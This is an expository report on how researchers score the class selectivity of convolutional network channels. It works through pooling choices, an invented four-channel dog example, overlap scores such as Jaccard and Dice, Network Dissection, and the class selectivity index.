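# Measuring how selectively neural network channels respond to classes

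## Channels, responses and classes

Class selectivity is the degree to which one part of a neural network responds to some kinds of input and not to others. A neural network is a long calculation whose numerical settings are trained, meaning that an optimisation procedure adjusts them example by example until the outputs are mostly right. A network trained to sort photographs ends up with hundreds or thousands of small feature detectors that nobody designed. Some respond to almost every photograph, and others to only a few. Researchers measure selectivity because a detector that responded to dogs and little else would make part of the calculation easier to understand. An observer could infer from its response that a picture probably contains a dog, and could switch it off to test whether the network needs it to recognise dogs. Several scores for selectivity exist, and they can give different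 results for the same detector.

### From an image to a response map

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue intensity at every pixel. Each layer of the network computes new grids from the previous ones. Most studies of class selectivity examine convolutional layers, which compute these grids using filters. A filter is a small block of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The layer places the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number under it, and records the sum of the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The recorded sums, laid out by position, form a response map, which many papers call a "feature map".

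The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through a small example. The input is two three-by-three grids, one holding the numbers 0 to 8 and the other 1 to 9, row by row. The filter has a two-by-two block for each grid, with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4. In the top left corner, the first block gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19 and the second gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×4 + 4×5 = 37, so the first entry of the filter's output map is 56. The other three positions give 72, 104 and 120. A second filter, with every weight one higher, turns the same input into 76, 100, 148 and 172. Each filter, together with the map it produces, is one channel, which detects a single feature everywhere in the image.

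Most networks then pass every entry of the map through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Sums of −3 and −300 both become 0. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ReLUs in every layer but the last of the networks they studied, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured responses after this step. Responses measured after the ReLU are never negative, so "off" can mean exactly zero.

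The channels of one layer become the input grids of the next. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) analyses VGG-M, a network whose five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 channels. Each position in a first-layer map depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and each position in a fifth-layer map depends on a patch of 139 by 139, which is large enough to hold a face. As the patches grow, the detectors change from mostly oriented edges in the first layer to textures, blobs and curves in the second, and to dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers in the later ones. The convolutional layers are followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. Every unit in these layers takes input from the whole previous layer and returns one number instead of a map. The final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category the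 network can predict.

A unit is anything in a network whose response to an input is a single number. Terminology varies in the literature. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" both for a single number in a fully connected layer and for an entire response map. Rafegas and colleagues use "neuron" for what this report calls a channel.

### One number per image

To compare a channel's responses across thousands of images, researchers usually reduce each map to one number, an operation known as pooling. The two common choices are the mean over all positions and the maximum. (Networks also pool internally. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has stages that keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood of a map. The pooling at issue here is something the experimenter does afterwards, to the readings.)

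Choosing between the maximum and the mean can reverse a comparison. Suppose a channel's map has 14 by 14 positions, 196 in all. In one photograph, a small dog sits in a corner, and the channel responds with 10 at four positions and 0 everywhere else. Another photograph has no dog, but a furry carpet produces a faint response of 0.5 at every position. The dog photograph scores higher by the maximum (10 against 0.5) but lower by the mean (40/196, about 0.2, against 0.5). The mean increases with the area a feature covers, while a single stray position can determine the maximum.

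Morcos and colleagues took the mean, as did Leavitt and Morcos. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the same averaging, after the ReLU, over 10,000 small photographs. Other papers use the maximum. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), a unit's score for a breast scan is its highest response anywhere in the image, which seems sensible when the informative region may be tiny. Bau, Zhu and colleagues also used the maximum, which they called "peak activation", when they tested single channels as classifiers in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

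Some comparisons skip the reduction and keep the response at every position. Vision transformers also allow this, because they cut the image into patches and each neuron gives one response per patch. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between separately trained models by correlating their responses position by position.

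### Labelled classes

A class is a set of images that share a label. People chose the labels, which come with the dataset. ImageNet, which much of this research uses, has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories of objects and animals. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and Places365 has 365 categories of scenes, such as kitchens and forests. In these datasets each image normally has one label, which applies to the whole picture. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labeled "sofa", it counts as a non-dog image, and a channel's response to the dog will appear to be a mistake.

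How finely the labels divide objects is also somewhat arbitrary. ImageNet has no general airplane class, only "airliner" and "warplane", so a good airplane detector would look like a detector of two classes unless the experimenter merged them.

The classes in a selectivity measurement do not have to be the ones the network was trained to recognize. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to sort scenes into the 365 Places categories. Five of those categories relate to aviation, including "hangar" and "runway", but none is "airplane", and scenes in these five do not always contain one. Channel 150 of the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, nevertheless responded strongly to airplanes. The researchers then showed the network ImageNet pictures, merged the two airplane classes, and labeled a picture "airplane" whenever the channel's peak response exceeded 23.4. This rule reached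 a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on airplanes with the success rate on everything else, so blind guessing scores 50% however rare airplanes are. The channel clearly carries information about airplanes, but people disagree about whether 85.6% is enough to call it an airplane detector.

### Single cells or whole populations

Neuroscientists disagreed about whether a single cell can represent a thing, or only the pattern across many cells can, long before the same disagreement arose about networks. The extreme version of the single-cell view is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT in 1969. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously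 proposed a similar idea, which he called "gnostic units". Researchers recording from epilepsy patients later found a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, however, it did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, and it did respond to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow alone. Barwich takes such cells as evidence for sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons jointly represents a thing and each neuron helps represent several things. A published reply, also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that they are grandmother cells, so part of the disagreement is over the definition. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, showed patients 500 ImageNet pictures in 50 categories and found that 121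 of 874 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus were selective for categories. Of these, 39 responded to a single category and 82 to several, about five on average. Recordings from the 82 were more useful for identifying which category a patient was looking at.

In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to every image in the dataset, which removes one obstacle to settling the question. The experimenters who found the Aniston neuron could show their patient only about 100 images. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) points out that nobody knows what else would have activated the neuron; one estimate was another 50 to 150 images. Researchers who study artificial networks still disagree, however. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues,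 2020) describes three camps: those who report grandmother cells in some networks, those who report object detectors that fall short of that, and those who stress the distributed pattern. Gale and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture, training task and selectivity measure explain some of the split. A channel also may not always be the right thing to study. Training adjusts all the channels of a layer together, so an edge detector may exist only as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several channels. Dravid and colleagues (2026) write that most neurons in today's large models are not easy to interpret.

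### Four channels and one hundred dogs

An invented example with four channels and 1,000 images illustrates the difficulty. The images fall into ten classes of 100 each. Five of the classes are animals, and one of those five is dogs. Each channel outputs a single number for every image, 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so no pooling is needed.

| Channel | Dogs that turn it on (of 100) | Other images that turn it on (of 900) | All images that turn it on |
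|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| D | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Channel C is on for every image of the five animal classes, which is where its 400 other images come from. Channel D is on for everything except dogs. The responses of real channels vary in strength, so someone has to decide how strong a response must be to count as "on".

Which of the four is selective for dogs?

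Most people would probably pick A, which is on for most of the dogs and seldom for anything else. B is on only for dogs, but it stays off for 80 of them, perhaps because it responds to one breed or to dogs seen from the front. In that case, "dog" is too broad a description of what it detects. Someone who wants to know what a channel's response means will lean towards B, but it isn't useful for finding all the dogs.

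Channel C detects every dog but does not distinguish dogs from the other animals, such as cats or horses if those are among the classes, so the natural description of it is an animal detector. Calling it unselective would be odd, since it separates the ten classes into two groups of five without error. Like the neurons that Cao and colleagues found, it responds to several categories, so a score based on one class at a time may undervalue it.

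Channel D is off for every dog and on for every other image. In ordinary speech it is the opposite of a dog detector, but its response distinguishes dogs from non-dogs in all 1,000 images, which neither A nor B can do. Gale, Martin and Bowers observed units of this kind in small artificial networks and called them "selectively off". They note that a brain uses energy every time a cell fires, so a selective neuron there is usually on for its category, whereas a network doesn't have this energy constraint. The next layer can use D as easily as it could use a channel that was on for dogs. If it gives D a weight of −1 and adds a constant of 1, the resulting unit, ReLU(1 − D), is on for all 100 dogs and for nothing else.

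## Overlap between the images that activate a channel and a class

A channel's activation cutoff is the rule that decides which of its graded responses count as "on", and the images that satisfy the rule form its activation set. Comparing a channel with a class then means comparing two sets of images, for which standard formulas exist. The cutoff matters because it fixes the size of the activation set, and size alone can rule out a high score.

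### Turning responses into a set

Zero is the obvious cutoff in a network with ReLUs, where every response is zero or positive. With this cutoff, using the mean or the maximum of a map counts the same images as on, since both exceed zero exactly when at least one position does. But this cutoff is very permissive. Suppose a map has 196 positions, and each has a 2% chance of a positive response, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are zero is 0.98 to the power 196, or about 2%, so the channel is on for about 98% of images even though nearly all of its map is zero. Neighbouring positions in a real map are far from independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

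A small positive cutoff excludes faint responses, if there is a principled way to choose it. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) sets a cutoff for each channel of a network that removes noise from images. When an image has no added noise, the channels should ideally not respond, but in practice they respond slightly. The researchers ran the whole dataset through the network without added noise and used each channel's largest average response as that channel's cutoff. This only works if there is a condition in which the channels should not respond, and an ordinary image classifier has no obvious equivalent.

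The other common approach is to rank the images by response and keep the strongest, either a fixed number of them (the top k) or a fixed share of the dataset (a top quantile). Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, keep a share α (α = 0.05 is the top 5%). They choose α separately for each score by trying several values on a small sample of units and keeping the best. Ranking doesn't depend on the scale of the responses, so the same number of images is kept for a channel whose responses reach 50 as for one whose responses reach 0.5.

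The drawback of a top-10% rule is that it gives every channel an activation set of the same size, regardless of how many images activate the channel. Channel B is on for 20 images, but the rule would give it 100, including 80 that drew no response. Channel C is on for 500 images, and the rule would keep only 100 of them. If C responded slightly more to every dog than to any other animal, those 100 would be exactly the dogs, and C would look like a perfect dog detector when it actually detects animals.

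A researcher can also apply the cutoff to every position in the map and compare the result with the pixels an annotator has marked as dog. The two sets then contain pixels instead of images. This solves the problem of the dog in a photograph labelled "sofa", but annotators must first outline the objects in thousands of pictures.

### Five scores for two sets

Write S for the activation set and K for the class. |S| is the number of images in S, S ∩ K contains the images in both sets, and S ∪ K contains the images in at least one. Five scores are in common use:

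- precision = |S ∩ K| / |S|
- recall = |S ∩ K| / |K|
- Jaccard index = |S ∩ K| / |S ∪ K|
- Dice coefficient = 2 |S ∩ K| / (|S| + |K|)
- overlap coefficient = |S ∩ K| / min(|S|, |K|)

Precision is the share of the activation set that belongs to the class, and recall is the share of the class that is in the activation set. Computer vision papers usually call the Jaccard index "intersection over union", or IoU, and machine learning papers call the Dice coefficient "F1".

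For channel A and the dogs, each set contains 100 images, and 80 images are in both. The union has 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 images, so the Jaccard index is 80/120, or about 0.67. The other values in the table are calculated the same way.

| Channel | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
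| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five scores leave out images outside both sets, because including them can give a high score to a channel that doesn't respond to the class. Accuracy, the share of images on which the channel and the label agree, includes them and gives channel B 92%. A channel that never turned on would get 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 images aren't dogs.

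Oikarinen and colleagues show that Dice = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. The two measures therefore always rank channels in the same order. Their values differ, though, so Dice scores from one paper are comparable with Jaccard scores from another only after conversion. For example, a Dice of 0.8 and a Jaccard of 0.67 describe the same overlap.

B and C tie because J, like Dice, is symmetric in precision and recall. Dividing the size of the union by the size of the intersection gives 1/J = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, so swapping precision and recall leaves J unchanged. B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and C has the reverse.

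The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller set, so it always equals the larger of precision and recall and ignores the other. It reaches 1 whenever one set lies inside the other. Channels B and C both score 1, because all of B's images are dogs and C's activation set contains all the dogs. A channel that was active for every image in the dataset would also score 1, and would do so for every class. This tolerance of different set sizes can be useful in other fields. *Automated Protocoling for MRI Exams*, which compares sets of diagnoses and scanning protocols, describes the overlap coefficient as better suited than Jaccard to sets of different sizes. When comparing a channel with a class, however, a difference in size is often what one wants to detect.

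The label also has to be narrowed for B but broadened for C. C's Jaccard index rises from 0.2 to 1 when it is measured against all 500 animals instead of the 100 dogs. Researchers can tell which correction a channel needs from its precision and recall together, but not from any single symmetric score.

### Two checks on the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into a test. They start with an imaginary "pet" neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is on for the dogs and the cat. Precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", since everything that turns the neuron on is a pet and an animal. Recall is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", since every dog and every cat turns it on. Only "pet" has a Jaccard index of 1.

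(Their paper attaches the names the other way round. They treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be on, so their "recall" is the share of the activation set that belongs to the class, which Gale and colleagues call precision. Anyone who compares the two papers has to swap the words.)

The tests apply the same idea to real units in vision and language models. One test randomly deletes half of the best-matching concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels to random inputs until the concept is twice as large, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests, and the researchers measured the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001.

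Precision never fell with extra labels, because its denominator is the activation set, which doesn't change, and extra labels can only add to the intersection. With labels missing, recall fell for only 46% of units, since deleting labels at random shrinks its numerator and denominator by about the same proportion. The Jaccard index and Dice both fell for 94% of units when labels were missing and for nearly 100% when there were extra ones. Accuracy failed both tests because the inputs outside both sets dominate its value.

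The researchers themselves say these tests are easy to pass, and in a further experiment the Jaccard index performed decently but not best. They took units whose function they already knew, mostly final-layer units that training had assigned to particular classes, and checked how consistently each score ranked the correct label above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets close to 0, Jaccard and Dice reached 0.81, recall 0.80 and precision 0.67. Correlation, which uses the graded responses and needs no activation cutoff, reached 0.88. They think the scores that need a cutoff did worse because reducing responses to on or off discards information and no single α suits every unit. That seems right, although, as they also point out, final-layer units may not be typical of channels in earlier layers.

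### What the set sizes allow

For given sizes of S and K, the Jaccard index is at most the smaller size divided by the larger. It reaches this maximum when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger, because the intersection is then the whole smaller set, which is as large as it can be, and the union is just the larger set.

Channels B and C both score 0.2, the highest score that the sizes of their activation sets allow. B's set has 20 images and the dog class has 100, so its maximum is 20/100. C's set has 500 images, so its maximum is 100/500. Channel A scores below its maximum of 1.

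The maximum possible Jaccard index can be very low in practice. An ImageNet class contains about one image in a thousand, so a channel that is active for a tenth of the dataset cannot score above about 0.01 for any single class, even if it is active for every image in that class. A low Jaccard index under a permissive cutoff may therefore be due more to the cutoff than to the channel.

One way to correct for this is to divide the score by its maximum. *Genome-wide enhancer annotations differ significantly in genomic distribution, evolution, and function*, which compares sets of DNA regions, reports such a "relative Jaccard". It computes the maximum as the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the observed union. The union then cancels, leaving the intersection divided by the size of the smaller set, which is the overlap coefficient. Dividing by the true maximum (smaller size over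 larger) gives A 0.67 instead of 0.8, but B and C still get 1. Both versions remove the penalty for a channel that activates on too many or too few images.

There is also a floor of sorts. Two sets will overlap somewhat even if they have nothing to do with each other, and large sets will overlap more. Suppose a channel turns on at random for a share p of the images, and the class makes up a share q. A share pq of the dataset then falls in both sets on average, and a share p + q − pq falls in at least one, which suggests a Jaccard index of about

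pq / (p + q − pq).

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is the exact expected value if each item's membership of each set is drawn independently at random. In that paper, the items are islands and lakes, and each set contains the places where a species occurs. If the set sizes are fixed in advance, as they are for the dogs, the formula is approximate, with an error of about 0.0002 for channel A.

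| Channel | Jaccard | Highest possible | Expected by chance | Jaccard minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| D | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The last column shows Chung and colleagues' centred coefficient. It breaks the tie between B and C in favour of B, because a channel that is active for half the dataset would include about 50 of the dogs by chance. It also gives D a negative score, which distinguishes a channel that tends not to activate for dogs from one that has no relation to them. However, B scores higher than C only because it activates for fewer images, and C would still be better for finding all the dogs.

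Chung and colleagues also provide a significance test for the difference from chance. A typical vision dataset has many thousands of images, so even quite small preferences would be significant. For channels, the size of the difference is therefore probably more useful than its p-value.

### Precision over the strongest images

The oldest published method considered here uses precision alone. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied what units respond to in two networks, one trained on the objects of ImageNet and the other on scenes. For each unit, they took the 60 images with the strongest responses and cut each one down to the region that drove the response. They then showed the 60 pieces to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker described what the pieces had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and assigned the description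 to one of six types, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers included three images to which the unit responded very weakly, and workers could not submit the task without rejecting them.

The unit's precision is the share of pieces that fit the worker's description. If 50 of the 60 pieces show lamps, the precision is 0.83. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit's description only if its precision exceeded 0.75, which was true of about 60% of the units in each layer.

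Two features of this procedure push the scores up. The worker names the class after seeing the activation set, so the label is fitted to the same images it then has to describe. The worker may also make the description as broad as necessary, and precision doesn't fall when a label is too broad, as the pet neuron showed. Nobody checks the lamps outside the top 60 images either, so a unit could fail to respond to nearly all the lamps in the dataset and still score 0.83.

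Gale and colleagues reran the measurement on AlexNet, using the dataset's own labels in place of the workers. They took the 60 strongest images for each unit and recorded the largest share that came from any one ImageNet category. This removes the freedom to invent a label after the fact, but a general dog detector whose top images were spread over many breeds would now score poorly. They used only the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly, or about 720 per category. Sixty images are about 8% of an average category, so perfect precision over the top 60 does not determine a unit's recall over the whole category. If one treats those 60 images as the whole activation set, the Jaccard index for an average category cannot exceed about 0.08.

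To find out what happened to the other 92%, they added scores that don't fix the cutoff beforehand. For "recall with perfect precision", they started from the image that activated the channel most strongly and moved down the ranking until they reached an image from another category. The score is the number of images before that point divided by the number of images in the category. It is 1 only if every image in the category ranks above all other images. A more lenient version allows up to 5% of the images counted to come from other categories.

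A third score, informedness, is recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is the share of images outside the class that turn the channel on. Gale and colleagues computed it for every category and every possible cutoff and kept the maximum. With the on/off responses of the invented channels, the informedness for dogs is 0.78 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.56 for C and −1 for D. On this score, C is well above B because C's 400 false alarms are out of 900 non-dogs, while B's 80 misses are out of only 100 dogs. The lowest possible score is −1, which a channel gets only if it turns on for every image outside the class and for none inside it.

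They found that top-60 precision gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity, and that the most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many images outside it, or both.

### Counting the classes among the top images

Precision can only be computed for a particular class. Rafegas and colleagues avoided choosing one by counting the classes needed to account for a channel's strongest responses. Their index uses the N image crops that activate the channel most, with N = 100 in their experiments.

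Each crop gets a weight, its response divided by the channel's highest response to any image. The relative frequency of a class is the sum of the weights of its crops divided by the sum of all the weights. The classes are then added up, starting with the most frequent, until they cover a chosen fraction of the total, called th. If that takes M classes, the index is

(N − M) / (N − 1).

The index equals 1 if one class is enough and 0 if every crop comes from a different class. In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-M, more than half of the channels had an index above 0.6, so at most 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared among their 100 crops. One of the highly selective channels in that layer responded to ladybirds.

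The researchers set th to 1, which means that every class that appears must be included to cover the whole total, however small its weight. The weights therefore don't affect M, which is the number of different classes among the 100 crops. For example, a channel with 90 ladybirds and ten images from ten other classes has M = 11 and an index of 0.90, and so does a channel whose 100 crops are divided about evenly among eleven classes. If th were 0.9 and all the responses were equally strong, the ladybird channel would need only one class and would have an index of 1, while the other would need ten and would have an index of 0.91.

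The meaning of a score also depends on how many classes the dataset has. 100 images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes come from about 95 different classes on average, so an unselective channel would score roughly 0.05. With ten classes, M cannot exceed 10, so no channel can score below 0.91. The index therefore suits ImageNet but would be nearly useless on CIFAR-10 unless one changed N or th.

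The index also measures something other than how well a channel matches one class. Channel C in the dog example is on for five classes, so any 100 of its images come from at most five classes, and its index is at least 0.96. Channel A has 80 dogs and 20 other images. If those 20 come from all nine remaining classes, A's index is 0.91. The animal detector, C, then scores higher than the dog detector, A, which is reasonable if "selective" means "confined to few classes" but wrong if it means "good at picking out one".

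### Network Dissection

The best-known overlap score for channels works on pixels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each channel as a tool for outlining one kind of thing, and measures how well its outlines match the ones people have drawn.

The Broden dataset merges several existing collections to provide pictures with outlines for many concepts. Its 1,197 concepts are objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and eleven colours. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels apply to individual pixels, but textures and scenes cover a whole picture.

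The scoring then goes as follows.

1. Run every picture in Broden through the network and keep the channel's full response map.
2. Pool the responses from all positions in all the pictures, and find the level that only 0.5% of them exceed. This level is the channel's activation cutoff, and every channel has its own.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture's annotations, by interpolating smoothly between neighbouring positions. In the deeper layers a map may have only 13 by 13 positions, so the outlines are bound to be soft.
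4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the cutoff.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and the pixels that are at least one of the two. Add up both counts over the dataset and divide the first total by the second.

The result is a Jaccard index for every pair of channel and concept. Each channel's label is the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04. The sums exclude images without any label of the relevant type, because nobody checked them for the concept.

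Adding up the intersections and unions across pictures before dividing gives large objects more influence. Suppose a dog fills 1,000 pixels of one picture, and the channel marks 600 pixels, 500 of them on the dog. The intersection is 500 and the union is 1,100. In another picture, a distant dog covers 100 pixels and the channel marks none, which adds 100 to the union and nothing to the intersection. The combined score is 500/1,200, or 0.42. Averaging the two pictures' separate scores would give 0.23.

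The 0.5% rule also caps the score, for the same reason as with whole images. Every channel marks about one pixel in 200. If walls covered 10% of all pixels, a wall detector could score at most 0.005/0.1, or 0.05, and a perfect detector of something that covered 0.05% of pixels could score at most 0.1. Only concepts that cover about 0.5% of pixels can score close to 1. A threshold of 0.04 therefore seems less lax than it did at first, and a difference in score between a wall channel and a lamp channel may reflect only how much area walls and lamps cover. Scenes are at a further disadvantage, because the label "kitchen" covers the whole picture, while a channel that responds to the stove in every kitchen marks only a small patch.

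To test whether the labels make sense to people, Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 strongest images for each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They restricted the comparison to channels that people had been able to interpret, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. In that layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the early layers to Broden's vocabulary, which has few words for the simple patterns that such channels detect. Sometimes the two kinds of label describe the same thing differently. For example, the algorithm labelled one channel "crosswalk" that people called "horizontal lines". *Interpreting Deep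 Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), describes another channel that raters took for a window detector and the algorithm matched to the texture "chequered".

The scores might also have little to do with the channels themselves, because with 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any combination of channels might match one. To test this, Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, so the rest of the network could in principle undo it and classify exactly as before. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. The individual channels therefore correspond to concepts in a way that random mixtures mostly don't. The experiment did not test whether some carefully chosen mixture would match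 a concept better than any single channel does.

### Comparing images by the channels they activate

Papers about channels also use the Jaccard index for a comparison that runs the other way. Imagine a large grid with a row for each image and a column for each channel, and a mark wherever the image turns the channel on. All the scores so far take one column and compare it with the rows that belong to a class. One can just as well take two rows and ask how many channels the two images have in common. A typical dog in the invented dataset turns on channels A and C, and another animal usually turns on C and D. One channel is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the Jaccard index of the two images is 1/3. That number describes how similar the images are to the network, and says nothing about which channel is selective for dogs. (The word "overlap" has at least one more meaning in this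 literature. Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Wise NNK Graphs*, use it for the extent to which an image has the same nearest neighbours in two different channels.)

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents an interactive tool built around comparing rows. For every image, the tool reduces each channel's map in a layer to one number. The user can choose between the mean, the maximum and two other summaries, and the default adds up all the responses whose size exceeds an automatically chosen threshold. The tool then ranks the layer's channels for that image and keeps the top fraction η, rounded up to a whole number of channels. With 500 channels and η = 0.1, each image gets a set of 50. If two images share 30 of these, the union has 70 and their Jaccard index is 0.43.

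The tool displays the results for all pairs of images as a grid of coloured cells, grouped by class. Two classes that share many channels appear as a dark block. In one example, the researchers used ten images per class and a late layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier. Bison shared many channels with oxen, and ibex with bighorn sheep, while the cats included for comparison shared few with the other animals. The researchers merged each pair into a broader class. In another example, tiger sharks and white sharks shared many channels, while images of Egyptian cats shared few even with one another.

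The tuning parameter η plays the same role here as the activation cutoff does for a channel. A low value keeps only the channels that respond most strongly to the image, and a high value also includes channels that respond less strongly. η also changes the baseline similarity. All the sets in a layer have the same size, so the maximum Jaccard index is always 1, but two images with unrelated sets will have an index of about η / (2 − η). This baseline is 0.05 for η = 0.1 and 0.33 for η = 0.5, and at η = 1 all images have the same set. Similarities computed with different values of η are therefore not comparable.

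Ranking channels against one another within an image favors channels that generally produce larger values, a problem that ranking images within a channel avoids. Such channels are in the top fraction for almost any image, and they raise the similarity of all pairs, related or not. The tool also measures values before the ReLU, and most of its summaries, including the default, ignore the sign. A channel whose values are all strongly negative can therefore count as one of the most active for an image, even though the ReLU would turn those values into zeros and the next layer would receive nothing from it.

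## Measures based on average responses, and where they disagree with overlap

Measures based on a channel's average response to each class don't need an activation cutoff, and they give strong responses more weight than weak ones. But averaging introduces its own distortions, and a channel can score near the maximum on these measures yet have low precision or recall.

### The class selectivity index

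Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from neuroscience. They average each channel's pooled responses over all the test images of each class. If a is the highest of these class averages and b is the mean response across all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

(a − b) / (a + b).

If responses are never negative, the index ranges from 0, for a channel whose average response is the same for every class, to 1, for a channel that responds to only one class. Some papers call it CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity).

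Channel A in the invented example has a mean response of 0.8 to dogs and about 0.02 to everything else, so its index is 0.78/0.82, or 0.95.

| Channel | Class with the highest mean | a | b | Index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dogs | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| B | dogs | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| C | any of the five animals | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| D | any class except dogs | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

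Channel B gets a perfect score although it misses 80 of the 100 dogs. For an on/off channel, a is the recall and b is the false-alarm rate, so the index is informedness (a − b) divided by a + b. This index depends only on the ratio of a to b. When b is zero, the index is 1 for any nonzero recall, so a channel that was on for a single dog would score as high as one that was on for all 100.

D scores close to zero because the index compares the class with the highest mean to the other classes, whereas dogs have an unusually low mean. Nine classes tie for the highest mean, so whichever of them is chosen, the mean across the other classes is only slightly lower. If the index were calculated for dogs instead, D would score −1, the lowest possible value. The class averages therefore contain the information that D separates dogs exactly, but the index loses it by always selecting the class with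 the highest mean.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a channel's response reduces uncertainty about the class. The last column of the table gives mutual information for the invented channels, assuming that A's 20 other images are spread evenly over the nine other classes. C scores highest because its response halves the number of possible classes, and B scores lowest because it does not respond to 98% of images. The two measures can also disagree in real networks. When Morcos and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales responses during training, the index fell and mutual information rose.

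Negative responses can push the index above 1. With a = 3 and b = −1, for example, it is 4/2 = 2. Several papers modify the index. *Feature contamination* (2024), which measured selectivity in networks that let some negative values through, puts absolute values in the denominator. This keeps the score at or below 1, but every channel with a positive a and a negative b then gets almost exactly 1, however small the difference between a and b. The paper also includes the preferred class in b, which would lower channel B's score from 1 to 0.82.

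*Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) uses another variant, which subtracts the lowest class mean from the highest and divides the difference by the highest. This corrects the score for D, which is now 1, but B and C also score 1 and A scores at least 0.97. A channel counts as highly selective if its mean response to just one class is near zero.

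### Several measures on one network

Gale and colleagues calculated the index and the set-based scores for the same units of AlexNet. They examined 233 channels of the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in the next two layers, fc6 and fc7, which are fully connected. In an earlier version of the comparison, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, reported the averages for each layer:

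| Layer | Mean class selectivity index | Mean precision over the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

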